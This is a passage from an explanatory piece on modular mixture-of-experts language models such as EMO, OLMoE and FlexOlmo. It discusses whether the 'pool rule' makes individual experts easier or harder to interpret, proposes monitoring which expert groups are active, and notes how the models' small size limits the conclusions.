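The pool rule might make single experts harder to describe. The bracket-closing expert that Herbst and colleagues found in OLMoE can perform one narrow operation because the router sends it tokens from all kinds of text. In EMO, the chemistry experts must together handle all the words in chemistry texts. They might still divide that work into narrow operations, but Wang and colleagues labelled clusters of tokens rather than single experts, so their results don't show whether this happens.

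Repeating Lasy and colleagues' cluster test on EMO could show whether pools make experts more coherent. If they do, an expert's features should fall into fewer clusters of meaning than the 11 or so in ordinary models.

Some uses of modules require less understanding. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring which groups of experts are active, so that a developer could investigate when a mathematics question strongly activates the experts for creative writing. They haven't tested this, but they did fine-tune a 32-expert subset separately and put it back into the full model. The full model then did better than before, though not as well as the subset by itself.

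All of these models are small by current standards. EMO has 14 billion parameters and solves about one in eight GSM8K problems. FlexOlmo has 37 billion parameters but only eight experts per layer, compared with EMO's 128, and each layer uses four of its eight experts for every token. Usable subsets would save the most memory in models with trillions of parameters, but these experiments don't show whether the pool rule would work at that scale.
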